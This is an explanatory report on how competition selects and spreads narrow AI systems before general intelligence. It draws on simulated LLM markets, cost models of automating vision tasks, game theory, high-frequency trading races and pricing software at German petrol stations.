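# How Competition Spreads Narrow AI Systems Before General Intelligence

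## What is narrow AI, and how can competition select it?

A narrow AI system is built and deployed for one bounded task or a small family of tasks, such as reading medical scans, flagging suspect card payments or steering a drone to a chosen target. Firms and armed forces have adopted some of these systems quickly, others slowly and many not at all. Economists call the decision to use a system "adoption" and the system's spread among possible users "diffusion". Competition is a common explanation for both. When a firm cuts its costs with a new system, its rivals have a reason to do the same, and when a state fields a new weapon, its neighbours have a similar reason to act. Cost, organisation and law also matter, and they sometimes discourage adoption even when competition encourages it. This report covers the period before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with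 the full range of human cognitive abilities.

### From single tasks to general intelligence

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), defined narrow AI as systems "designed to do deliberately constrained tasks". Horowitz's examples were the version of IBM's Watson that played the quiz show Jeopardy, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. Horowitz placed AI on a continuum from programs like AlphaGo, which have no prospect of doing anything beyond their task, to a superintelligent general intelligence that could think for itself and design solutions to a broad class of problems. "Transformative AI", which goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, sits between the two, closer to the general end.

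General-purpose models now occupy much of that middle ground. A general-purpose model is a single AI model that people use for many different tasks without rebuilding it for each. It is usually a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. Horowitz uses "general-purpose" in a different sense when describing AI as a whole as a general-purpose technology, comparable to electricity or the combustion engine because so many products can contain it. In that sense, even a narrow system like AlphaGo is a product of a general-purpose technology.

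"Narrow" describes the range of tasks an AI system can do, not how well it does them. A 2023 Google DeepMind table of AI levels, reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, lists the chess engine Stockfish and the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as superhuman narrow AI, better at their tasks than any person. The table lists language models twice, as competent narrow AI for tasks such as writing short essays and simple code, and as "emerging" AGI when judged as a whole. The ratings are badly out of date, but the two entries still illustrate why language models are hard to classify, since how general a model looks depends on which tasks one counts.

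A narrow service can run on a general-purpose model. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) told Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's general-purpose model, in two sentences that it was an assistant for an arithmetic-answering service and should submit a number. A customer of such a service would be using a narrow system, but only those two sentences make it narrow, and the operator could rewrite them in a minute. AlphaGo, by contrast, is narrow because of how DeepMind built it.

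The other case is a combination of narrow systems. In 2018 Horowitz suggested that overlapping narrow systems could together support command and control by analysing large data sets and making forecasts to direct soldiers or other algorithms. Each system would have a bounded task, but together they would do much of the work of a headquarters staff. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reported that groups of advanced AI agents were already recommending actions to commanders in battle. Nobody has proposed how many components such a combination would need before it stopped being narrow, and it is hard to see how anyone could set that number.

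### Before which general intelligence?

As of December 2026, general-purpose models are widely used, including by people who study AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, discloses that three language models wrote most of its prose while human researchers directed and checked them. Leading researchers still place AGI in the future. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in September that it was too early to declare that AGI had been achieved (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

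Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, says AGI must exhibit all the cognitive abilities that humans have, so strong scores on narrow tests do not count. "And I mean all", he said in an interview quoted in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes a test he has proposed, which he calls the Einstein Test. It would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. When heise online quoted him, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. Earlier in 2026 he expected it in three to five years, and by October in two to three.

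The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports on an interview with Hannah Fry in which Legg distinguishes two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and "full AGI" covers the entire human range, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg would accept that a system had reached AGI if it passed all the typical tasks and teams of people with complete access to it could find no weak point after months of searching. He put the chance of minimal AGI by 2028 at 50 percent.

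The two forecasts sound alike but concern different things. Hassabis's date of roughly 2028 or 2029 is for something close to Legg's full AGI. In the interview with Fry, Legg expected full AGI three to six years after the minimal kind, which would mean the early 2030s. So the phrase "before general intelligence" covers a different stretch of time depending on whose definition one takes, and other definitions stretch it much further:

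- In 2021 Fortune described AGI as a single piece of software that can handle multiple tasks. Current general-purpose models clear that bar easily, and on this reading the period is already over.
- Sarma and colleagues define AGI mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They also report a large 2023 survey of AI researchers. Its median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which requires deployment as well as ability. These dates are old for such a fast-moving field. The 69-year gap between them is the more useful finding, since it came from a change of question within one survey.
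- Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026), in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, expect that AGI may arrive as societies of agents whose collective capacities exceed those of any one model. If they are right there may be no clear date at all, because general ability could build up out of specialised parts much like Horowitz's command systems.

By Hassabis's definition, the period before general intelligence is still under way in December 2026, and it may last only a few more years. A narrow system that needs ten years to reach most of its possible users may therefore face a general competitor about halfway through that time.

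### Selection in three steps

The idea that competition "selects" systems comes from biology. It requires that systems vary, that some variants do better than others, and that people copy the better ones more often, so that the next generation resembles them. A selection pressure is any condition that makes systems with some traits more likely than others to be kept, bought or copied. The safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems outside the laboratory will eventually meet all three requirements for selection. Pilgrim and colleagues deliberately created these conditions in a laboratory.

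The experimenters simulated markets for an arithmetic service. Each run had 20 agents that used the same model and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instruction a model receives before any question. In each of 25 rounds, every agent answered the same problem, which involved multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Agents began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units. In the other, errors were free, but each token of output (a short piece of text, often part of a word) cost one unit. The experimenters replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

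The payment rules determine what an agent needs to survive. Where errors cost 500, an agent breaks even at 80 percent accuracy, since 100 − 500 × 0.2 = 0. The starting agents got 37 percent right, so they lost about 215 units a round. Where tokens cost money, an agent breaks even at 100 tokens an answer, and the starting agents used about 309. After 25 rounds, averaged over ten runs of each market, accuracy had risen to 94 percent in the market that charged for errors. In the market that charged for tokens, token use had fallen to 160 an answer and accuracy to 10 percent.

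The agents were not told the rules and had no feedback or memory, so strategy cannot explain the result. Accuracy fell even though no one was paying for wrong answers. Models that write out more of their working get more sums right (the correlation between tokens and accuracy across agents was 0.82), so when the market penalised the working, it also lowered accuracy. A trait can spread or vanish because it is correlated with another trait that buyers pay for.

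The experimenters built bankruptcy and copying into the design, so the study shows what happens once the three steps are in place, but not how often real markets have all three.

### One fraud detector at three levels

In an economy, the steps can occur at three levels: buyers choose among products, organisations that use the products survive or fail, and developers copy the designs that sell. For example, suppose two firms sell banks software that blocks suspicious card payments. Out of every million payments, 1,000 are fraudulent. Detector A catches 80 percent of the frauds and wrongly blocks one honest payment in 200. Detector B catches 85 percent and wrongly blocks one in 50. Each missed fraud costs the bank $200, and each wrongly blocked payment costs it $5 in phone calls and lost fees. For each million payments, A costs the bank about $65,000 ($40,000 in missed fraud and $25,000 in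 false alarms), and B costs it about $130,000 ($30,000 and $100,000).

A bank that tests both products will choose A, although B is better at catching fraud. Banks that skip the test may copy a peer that seems to be doing well. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models this kind of copying among 512 simulated users of AI assistants. Each user compares results with a random peer and copies that peer's choice with a probability that rises with the gap in success. The users never all settled on one choice but kept fluctuating around a favoured region, so selection by buyers can leave several products in use.

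*Organisations.* Banks with detector A keep slightly more money, and if they grow, the detector spreads as they expand, without another decision to buy it. This kind of selection is probably weak for most narrow systems. The difference between A and B is six and a half cents a payment, which will seldom determine whether a bank survives. A bank that grows because of its mortgage business will also spread whatever detector it owns, even a bad one.

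*Developers.* Rival software firms see A outselling B and build detectors with few false alarms. A's maker bases its next version on A. Copying is unusually cheap at this level. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) points out that a successful algorithm, unlike a skilled employee, can go into many organisations at once, and Hammond and colleagues note that duplication lets a developer spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Developers also supply new variation. If they ignored sales, banks would keep choosing between the same two products.

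Selection at different levels can favor different systems. Suppose the bank shifts the cost of false alarms onto its customers. It now pays $40,000 with A and $30,000 with B, so it buys B, and developers who watch sales copy B. Selection among banks favors A only later, if enough annoyed customers leave. The problem arises here, as it did when accuracy collapsed in the token market, because the chooser does not bear a cost of its choice.

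### Spread without selection

A system can also spread to every bank in the country without outcompeting any alternative. Banks may buy a detector because other banks have announced that they own one (fashion), because a government or a vendor with patient investors pays part of the price (subsidy), or because a regulator orders them to install it (command). The sales curve may look the same in each case.

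*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) separates copying from selection algebraically. Agents either use AI or work without it, and now and then one of them compares payoffs with another and may switch. When payoffs guide the switching only weakly, the expected change in x, the share of agents using AI, over a period in which each agent gets on average one chance to revise, is

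μ(1 − 2x) + (1 − μ) · N/(N − 1) · (β/2) · x(1 − x) · D

Here N is the number of agents, μ is the chance that a revision is a random switch, β measures how strongly payoffs guide copying, and D is the average payoff advantage of using AI. With β = 1 and D = 0.2, a non-user who meets a user switches with probability 0.55, while a user who meets a non-user gives up AI with probability 0.45. With D = 0, both probabilities are one half. Agents copy as often as before, but they switch in both directions at equal rates, so copying doesn't change adoption on average and the second term disappears. The same is true when copying ignores payoffs.

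A product could still win a third of a market by luck alone. Pilgrim and colleagues ran a third set of populations with no payments, removing two agents at random each round and replacing them with reworded copies of randomly chosen ones. By the last round, only 6.7 of the 20 founding lineages survived on average, and the largest made up 32 percent of the population, up from 5 percent at the start. Accuracy also drifted from 38 to 67 percent, perhaps because the model that reworded the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. With ten runs, that drift was not statistically significant, but it equals about half of the rise in the market that punished errors, and someone who had watched only that market would have credited selection with the whole rise. Real fashion is less neutral than either model because people tend to copy whatever is already common, which can make a useless product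 widespread.

Control groups are rare outside the laboratory, so the most direct evidence comes from comparing banks that bought the detector with similar banks that did not. Researchers can check whether losses fell, and whether later buyers responded to those results or had signed before any existed. They can also watch what happens when a subsidy for the detector, or an order to use it, ends. If banks then drop the detector, its merits were not what kept it in use. Keeping it is weaker evidence that it works well, because replacing software is expensive and banks may keep a poor system for that reason alone.

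Differences between markets may be the best clue to whether competition selected a system. The same starting population went in opposite directions under Pilgrim and colleagues' two payment rules, and real selection should produce a similar pattern. Banks for which false alarms are expensive should end up with A, and banks for which they are cheap should end up with B. If all the banks have the same detector regardless of what false alarms cost them, they are more likely to be following fashion or orders.

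In some cases, competition will remain mixed with other causes of adoption. A subsidy changes a buyer's payoffs, so a bank that chooses a subsidised product is still following those payoffs, but its choice is little evidence of the software's merit. Some products become more valuable as more people use them, which makes popularity a real benefit and harder to distinguish from fashion. Command is the most difficult case because armies depend on it. When a defence ministry orders every brigade to use a targeting system, the system's spread within that army is no evidence of merit. But the ministry may have given the order because a rival's system worked, and competitive pressure between armies can be severe. According to Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, whether an army can respond to that pressure depends on its money and its ability to reorganise.

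## Which tasks are worth automating with a narrow system?

Many studies of AI and work count the tasks that AI could do, a measure economists call "exposure". Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* cites an estimate that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by large language models. But exposure leaves out cost. A firm has little reason to buy a machine, however capable, if its employees do the task more cheaply.

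### The break-even test

A firm gains from automating a task when the labour it saves is worth more than the cost of building and running the system. Suppose n workers do the task. Over the system's life, automation saves the firm s in labour costs for each worker and adds c in computing costs. The firm also pays a fixed cost F to build and maintain the system, which stays the same however much the firm uses it. Automation pays when

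n(s − c) > F

The smallest workforce that justifies the system is therefore F/(s − c). *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this threshold the "minimum viable scale" and uses a small bakery to show how much it matters.

The bakery has five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year, and checking ingredients for spoilage makes up about 6 percent of their duties. A camera system that took over the checks would save 5 × $48,000 × 0.06 = $14,400 a year. The researchers put the cost of a system at $1,765,000 to build and $242,840 a year to maintain. Over the system's five-year life, at the researchers' discount rate of 5 percent, the bakery would save about $65,000 and spend about $2.9 million.

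Running the system costs almost nothing by comparison. Even if the computer needed as many hours as the bakers, which is far too pessimistic, it would cost $48 a year for each baker and save $2,880. Before any spending on data or training, the system breaks even at about 222 bakers, or about 150 if the savings include benefits as well as salaries. An industrial bakery might employ that many, but no neighbourhood bakery would.

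Svanberg and colleagues applied the same test to US businesses outside farming. They went through O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation, and picked out by hand 420 tasks that a computer vision system could take over, such as inspecting products or reading medical images. They then surveyed people who knew the jobs on how accurate a worker has to be. Finally, they estimated the cost of a system that would match that accuracy and completely replace the worker on the task, and compared it with the wages that firms of each size pay for the task.

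Only 23 percent of the wages that businesses paid for vision tasks went to tasks worth automating. About 36 percent of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8 percent included one that the employer would gain by automating. Vision tasks accounted for 1.6 percent of US pay, so those worth automating accounted for about 0.4 percent.

The weakest input is probably the engineering cost. The researchers took it from a single IBM project that forecast demand from time series, not images, and applied it to all 420 tasks. When they cut engineering costs by four-fifths, or changed any other single cost, the result never rose above 33 percent. They also tried a "bare-bones" system with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, which cost $165,000 to build and $122,840 a year to maintain. Even then, firms would gain by automating tasks that account for only 49 percent of vision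 wages.

So the exact figure of 23 percent is fragile, but the finding that firms could automate more tasks than they would gain from automating is robust. This is because few firms employ many people on any one visual task. Some tasks would not justify even a $1,000 system, while a few would justify one that cost $100 million. Between these extremes, the cost has to fall by a large multiple to make each further group of tasks worth automating.

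The researchers also found that their two measures, exposure to computer vision and closeness to break-even, together explained 10.9 percent of the variation in unemployment risk across US occupations from 2010 to 2020, slightly more than the best earlier exposure measure. This only weakly supports the cost model, because computer vision could have caused little of that unemployment. The measures probably reflect other features of the same jobs.

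### Paying for accuracy

The 2024 study gives a firm two choices: replace the worker on a task or leave the task alone. In practice, a firm can also buy a less accurate system and keep people for the cases it can't settle. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, who include several of the same researchers, add this option by letting the firm choose the system's accuracy, a. The firm then minimises

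C = W(1 − δ·r(a)) + κ(a)

W is what the firm would pay people to do the whole task, and δ is the share of the task that depends on sight. r is the share of that visual work the AI takes over, which rises with accuracy, and κ is the cost of a system with accuracy a. The firm automates nothing if no level of accuracy brings C below W. If the best r is 1, the AI does all the visual work, which is called full automation. If the best r is between 0 and 1, the AI does part of the visual work and people do the rest, which is partial automation.

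The result depends on how fast κ rises. AI systems improve predictably with more data, more training and larger size, but each improvement costs more than the last. To measure this for vision, Li and colleagues took a standard image-recognition model and trained it further in 80 set-ups that varied the model's size, the number of training images and the number of categories it had to tell apart. They fitted a curve to 4,000 measurements of the model's errors.

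For a task with two categories, such as "defective" and "sound", a small system could automate 80 percent of the visual work. A larger one, with four times the data and 100 times the training computation, could automate 91 percent. With 500 categories, the same increase raised the share from 35 to 75 percent. Most of a simple task can therefore be automated with little data and computation, but the last few percent require far more. Harder tasks need large amounts of both before the system is much use.

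### Turning accuracy into labour saved

A system that is right 90 percent of the time does not necessarily save 90 percent of the work, so the researchers needed a way to get from accuracy to working time. They used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Sorting an image into a category means ruling out possibilities, and entropy measures how much ruling out remains. They assume that a person's time on the task is proportional to the uncertainty that the person has to remove. The AI's share of the visual work is then

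r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is the uncertainty left after the AI answers, and H_req is the uncertainty left after a competent worker finishes, which is above zero because workers also make mistakes. r reaches 1 when the AI is as accurate as the worker.

For example, a zoologist identifying an animal must choose among about 260 possible species, according to the study. If all are equally likely, the starting uncertainty is ln 260, or about 5.56. Suppose software narrows the choice to ten equally likely species. The remaining uncertainty is ln 10, or about 2.30. If the zoologist must end up certain, the software has provided (5.56 − 2.30)/5.56, or 59 percent, of the required reduction in uncertainty.

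This is the most original part of the model and also the easiest to doubt. Its main support is the Hick-Hyman law, a finding from the 1950s that reaction time rises in proportion to the entropy of the choice a person faces. Those experiments measured quick reactions to simple signals, but a zoologist with a shortlist of ten still has to examine the animal, which may take nearly as long as before. Li and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which radiologists given an AI's predictions did not always make more accurate diagnoses. If people recheck what the AI has already done, the formula overstates the saving.

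### Why firms often stop short of full automation

As the AI removes more uncertainty, the labour saved rises at a constant rate, while the cost of the system rises at an increasing rate. A firm should keep buying accuracy until the next improvement costs more than the labour it saves. Suppose a firm expects to spend $10 million on the visual part of a task over five years. The example below uses invented system costs and leaves out running costs.

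| Share of visual work done by AI | Cost of system | Net saving for one firm | Net saving if ten such firms share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4 million | $4 million | $76 million |
| 91% | $6 million | $3.1 million | $85 million |
| 100% | $12 million | −$2 million | $88 million |

On its own, the firm does best at 80 percent. Going to 91 percent would save another $1.1 million in labour but cost $2 million, and full automation would lose money. A study that allowed only full replacement would count this task as not worth automating.

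To estimate the model's inputs for real jobs, Li and colleagues used the 420 vision tasks from the 2024 study, which span 263 occupations. They surveyed 3,778 US adults, recruited online, who had at least two years' work experience and said they knew the occupation. The paper calls these respondents domain experts, though most would not be experts in the ordinary sense. Respondents estimated how often workers get the task wrong, and how often someone guessing blindfolded would. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how many separate visual decisions each task involves, how many categories each decision has, and how much of the task depends on sight. Five researchers then checked its estimates.

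When each firm has to build its own system, 10.8 percent of the pay for this visual work is worth automating. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points of that and full automation for 2.4. The share is this high, even though more than 99.99 percent of firms would automate nothing, because the few firms that would automate are very large.

### Why 23 percent became 11

Taken together, the two results might suggest that automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026. They don't show this. Adding a partial option should, if anything, make more tasks worth automating, because firms that would reject full replacement can now buy something cheaper. The fall must come from other changes in the model, and Li and colleagues do not explain it. Their cost assumptions are generally higher, though:

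| Assumption | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Building the system | $1.77 million | $2.14 million |
| Maintenance per year | $243,000 | $295,000 |
| Training rounds during development | 1 | 1,000 |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Cost of a labelled image | Survey estimate | Eight workers' time, with a minimum of 5 cents |
| Use made of rented chips | 85% | 40% |
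| Systems needed | One per task | One per visual decision within the task |

The newer study's higher engineering costs are mostly an adjustment for inflation, and it also uses more recent wages, so these costs probably explain little of the difference. Data costs are a likelier cause. Over five years, the 2024 model includes the cost of an initial set of images and five replacements, while the 2026 model includes an initial set and 30 replacements. The 2026 model also assumes that eight people are paid to label each image, and it repeats all these data costs for every visual decision. A driver's vehicle inspection can involve 20 such decisions, from oil level to washer fluid. On the benefit side, the newer study counts only the savings from the visual part of each task. When the 2024 team tested its model, data costs were among the assumptions that mattered most, while retraining more often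 made little difference by itself.

Both percentages are estimates, not measurements of what firms have done. For a firm building its own system, the two studies' estimates range from about 11 percent to 49 percent in the bare-bones case. Better software tools should raise the true figure, as would a general-purpose model that could do the task without further training. But in all of these scenarios, most of the pay for vision tasks would still not be worth automating one firm at a time.

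### Sharing one system

Which tasks are worth automating depends heavily on whether firms share a system. In the invented example, ten firms using the same system save ten times as much labour for the same fixed cost, and full automation goes from the worst choice to the best. A supplier could achieve this by selling one system to a whole industry, an arrangement known as AI-as-a-service.

Li and colleagues estimate that the share of pay worth automating would rise from 10.8 percent to 96.7 percent if all the firms in an industry group (a fairly narrow category in the official US classification) shared a system for each task. Sharing across the whole economy would raise it to 99.6 percent, compared with 88 percent in Svanberg and colleagues' estimate. The two studies' estimates for firms acting alone differ by a factor of two, but both studies found that sharing would make most visual work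 worth automating.

Sharing a system between firms also weakens one of Li and colleagues' main conclusions. They argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. In their results, this holds mainly when each firm builds its own system. With one system for the whole economy, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 points. Even where an industry group would choose partial automation, the AI does 93 percent of the visual work on average.

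Some jobs would still be divided between people and machines. At the industry-group level, zoologists' visual tasks take up about 13 percent of their time, and the model automates less than half of that because telling some 250 species apart is hard. Airport security screeners mostly sort images into a handful of categories, and the model automates nearly all their visual work. "Full" automation covers only the visual part of a task, so a screener who spots a suspicious bag with the software's help may still have to open it.

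The extent of this sharing is much less certain. The calculation adds up the wages of everyone who does a task and compares the total with the cost of one system, as if an industry were a single buyer. But suppliers have to find customers and persuade them one at a time. According to Brookings, sharing also depends on suppliers keeping prices at competitive levels, and high fixed costs could leave some markets with a single supplier. A monopolist could keep much of the saving and set a price that some firms would refuse.

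One system may also not suit every firm. O*NET lists interpreting X-rays and interpreting ultrasounds as one task, but software that finds broken bones may be useless for finding tumours. Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted software to identify its own parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. No outside supplier was likely to have enough pictures of those parts, and firms often have good reasons not to hand over such data. Brookings calls this firm-specific work the "last mile" of customisation. Each firm that needs it must pay some of the fixed cost that a shared system would have spread across firms.

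The 2024 team simulated how the spread of shared systems would affect the pace of automation. If the reach of these systems grew by 20 percent a year, a large share of vision work would become worth automating within a decade. At 5 percent a year, reaching that share would take decades. Both growth rates are assumptions, so the simulation shows only how much the pace of automation depends on suppliers' success in finding customers.

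### Do businesses avoid costly tasks?

Data in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) appears at first to contradict this emphasis on cost. The report covers a million requests that businesses' software sent to Anthropic's model Claude in August 2025. The businesses pay for each token of text they send or receive, so long, complicated jobs cost more. If cost decided what businesses automate, one might expect them to favour the cheap jobs.

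Across occupational categories, a 1 percent higher average cost was associated with about 3 percent more use. Computing and mathematical tasks, for example, cost over 50 percent more than sales tasks but made up 44 percent of the requests, more than any other category. The researchers conclude that cost plays an "immaterial role" in the overall pattern, and that what Claude can do and how much the work is worth matter more.

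Tasks that cost more are usually bigger, though. Writing a program uses more tokens than answering a question about store merchandise, but the labour it saves is also more expensive. When the researchers compared tasks that were similar in occupation and in how people worked with Claude, a 1 percent higher cost was associated with 0.29 percent less use. By that estimate, making a task 10 percent cheaper would increase its use by only about 3 percent. They call this analysis preliminary, and it compares different tasks at one time instead of tracking how use changed when a price changed.

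The break-even test predicts a weak response to token prices when running costs are small. Token charges are part of c, the cost of using a system that already exists. In the bakery example, doubling c would raise the break-even point only from 222 bakers to 224. The bakery didn't automate because of F, and Anthropic's data contains no information about F. The data also covers only businesses that had already adopted Claude, so it would not include a firm that found the set-up too expensive.

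Another finding by Appel and colleagues suggests that set-up costs remain important with a general-purpose model. Businesses gave Claude much more background material for complex tasks, and across tasks, 1 percent more input was associated with only 0.38 percent more output. The material for programming is usually already collected in the firm's code repository, but some of the material for a sales strategy may be known only to the account managers. The researchers suggest that many firms would have to collect and reorganise their information before they could use AI for such work. This is a fixed cost that the price of a token does not include.

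### Tools that need a new workflow

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call AI tools that fit an existing workflow "point solutions" and those that require a new one "system solutions". The card-fraud detectors in the previous section are point solutions. A bank already decides whether to approve each payment, so it can replace the software that makes the decision without changing the rest of the process. A tool that is useful only if other people also change what they do is a system solution.

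Both vision studies treat every system as a point solution, which assumes that a firm can give a visual task to a machine and leave the rest of the job unchanged. That is doubtful even in the bakery. If bakers notice bad flour while scooping it, a camera that checks the flour would save them no time. To benefit from the camera, the bakery might have to inspect deliveries at the door and change who handles them.

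Reorganisation adds a term to each side of the break-even test:

n(s − c) + B > F + R

R is the cost of reorganising, including retraining staff and any output lost during the change. B is the gain from the new arrangement beyond the labour saved on the original task, such as faster production or a better product. Svanberg and colleagues acknowledge that B could be large in the long run, citing the adoption of electricity as a precedent, but they do not estimate it. B may be most of the benefit for some systems. Competition can also affect the calculation, because a firm that doesn't change may lose customers to one that does.

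R matters most for the estimates of 88 and 99.6 percent. A supplier can spread F across thousands of customers, but each customer has to reorganise its own premises and retrain its own staff. Sharing F therefore makes point solutions much cheaper, but a large part of the cost of system solutions remains. If B is small, a reorganisation costing more than about $65,000 would make even a free system not worth adopting for the five-baker bakery.

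## When does rivalry force firms to adopt?

The break-even test compares a firm's costs with and without a system and assumes the firm keeps its customers either way. A firm with rivals can't assume this, because if a competitor adopts a system and cuts its prices, the firm may lose business by not adopting one too. A system that was not worth buying last year may therefore be worth buying now.

### A game with two firms

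Suppose two firms share a market, and each decides whether to adopt a system without knowing what the other will do. The table gives their profits in two versions of the game. In the second, adopting costs 4 more.

| | Basic game | Adoption costs 4 more |
|---|---|---|
| Neither adopts | 10 each | 10 each |
| One adopts | 13 for the adopter, 6 for its rival | 9 for the adopter, 6 for its rival |
| Both adopt | 8 each | 4 each |

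In the basic game, if a firm's rival does not adopt, the firm earns 13 by adopting and 10 by not adopting. If the rival adopts, the firm earns 8 by adopting and 6 by not adopting. Adopting is better in either case, so it is a dominant strategy. Both firms adopt, and both earn 8 when they could have earned 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which people often also see in arms races between states and in races between AI developers that neglect safety. A promise to hold back would not help, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

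The extra cost reverses the result. A lone adopter now earns 9 instead of 10, and a firm that matches its rival earns 4 instead of 6, so neither firm adopts.

Costs between these two cases produce a split market, in which only one firm adopts. In the basic game, a firm gains 3 by adopting first but only 2 by matching a rival. If adoption costs 2.5 more than in that game, a lone adopter earns 10.5. Its rival is badly hurt, but still does better to hold out and earn 6 than to adopt and earn 5.5.

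The payoffs leave out customers, so a trap for firms may be good or bad for everyone else. When both firms adopt in the basic game, their joint profits fall from 20 to 16, and the table does not show where the missing 4 went. If the firms passed their savings on as lower prices, the 4 went to customers, and adoption was bad only for the owners. If each firm bought an advertising system to win back buyers it had lost to the other's system, the money was spent on two systems that cancel each other out. Customers could also lose if the machines give worse service than the people they replaced.

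### The speed race in share trading

High-speed trading is close to the basic game. Suppose a trading firm has offered to sell shares at £10.00 when news raises their value to £10.02. Until the firm cancels its offer, anyone can buy at the old price and make 2p a share. The exchange processes messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the fastest trader wins. The programs that compete for these trades are extremely narrow, because spotting the opportunity takes almost no judgement.

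Standard market data records only the orders that succeed, which hides the losers of a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, used every message that passed between traders and the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, for the 350 large companies in the FTSE 350 index. The data held about 2.2 billion messages, including the failed ones. The researchers counted a set of messages as a race when it met four conditions:

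- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- Either all of them were trying to trade, or some were trying to trade while others were trying to cancel.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The second message came too soon after the first to be a reaction to it.

For the last condition, the researchers added the exchange's processing time for the first message, typically about 150 microseconds (millionths of a second), to the fastest trader reaction time they could find, 29 microseconds. They capped the total at 500 microseconds.

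The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Some races were so close that small random delays inside the exchange decided them, and in about 4 percent of races the winning message had arrived after the losing one. A share's races took a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 percent of the value traded.

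The average race was worth only about £2. But firms that post offers have to allow for losing such races, so they set slightly worse prices for everyone. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about half a basis point of the value traded, or £50 on a trade of £1 million. They estimate that investors' cost of trading would be 17 percent lower without the races. They also extended the British results to share markets worldwide and arrived at about $5 billion a year. That figure is less certain and ranged from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how close together messages had to be to count as a race.

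The $5 billion is the prize, not the amount firms spend to win it, but it helps explain the spending. A firm gains by being faster than its rivals, and if all of them speed up equally, the same prize remains. Over about a decade, traders went from measuring their speed in thousandths of a second to millionths and even billionths. They bought microwave links, specialised chips and space next to the exchanges. By 2021, some were turning to dedicated satellite links between continents. The gaps measured in 2015 are probably shorter now.

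Even here, rivalry did not force every trader to join the race. Six firms won 82 percent of the races. Traders outside the six did little of the sniping but posted 58 percent of the offers that snipers took. Like the second firm in the split market, they may have found it cheaper to accept the losses than to match the leaders.

The pressure to spend also comes from the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. If an exchange collected orders for a fraction of a second and processed them as a batch, a lead of five microseconds would be worth almost nothing. Budish and other economists had proposed such auctions before the London study.

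### Pricing software at petrol stations

Software that sets petrol prices became widely available in Germany in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied what happened to stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices. No public record listed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers inferred it from the prices, which German stations must report as soon as they change them.

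*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary by two members of the research team, describes how the team identified adopters. The researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed sharply within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

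Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station with an ambitious manager might both buy software and raise its margins. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that brands often help their stations pay for new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. The estimate could still be wrong if brands that promoted the software changed their pricing policy in some other way at the same time.

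Stations with no local competitor had no significant increase in margins after adopting the software. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it, and then by almost 40 percent. If the software raised margins mainly by predicting demand better, stations without competitors should have gained too. It more likely raised them by weakening competition.

Software that matches price cuts quickly may discourage stations from making them. Suppose two stations both charge €1.60 a litre, and one cuts its price by 2 cents. If the other takes half a day to notice, the first wins many of the other's customers in the meantime. If software matches the cut within minutes, the first station wins almost nobody and earns 2 cents less on every litre, so it has little reason to cut. Where all stations had adopted the software, they became more likely to respond immediately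 to a rival's price cut with one of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

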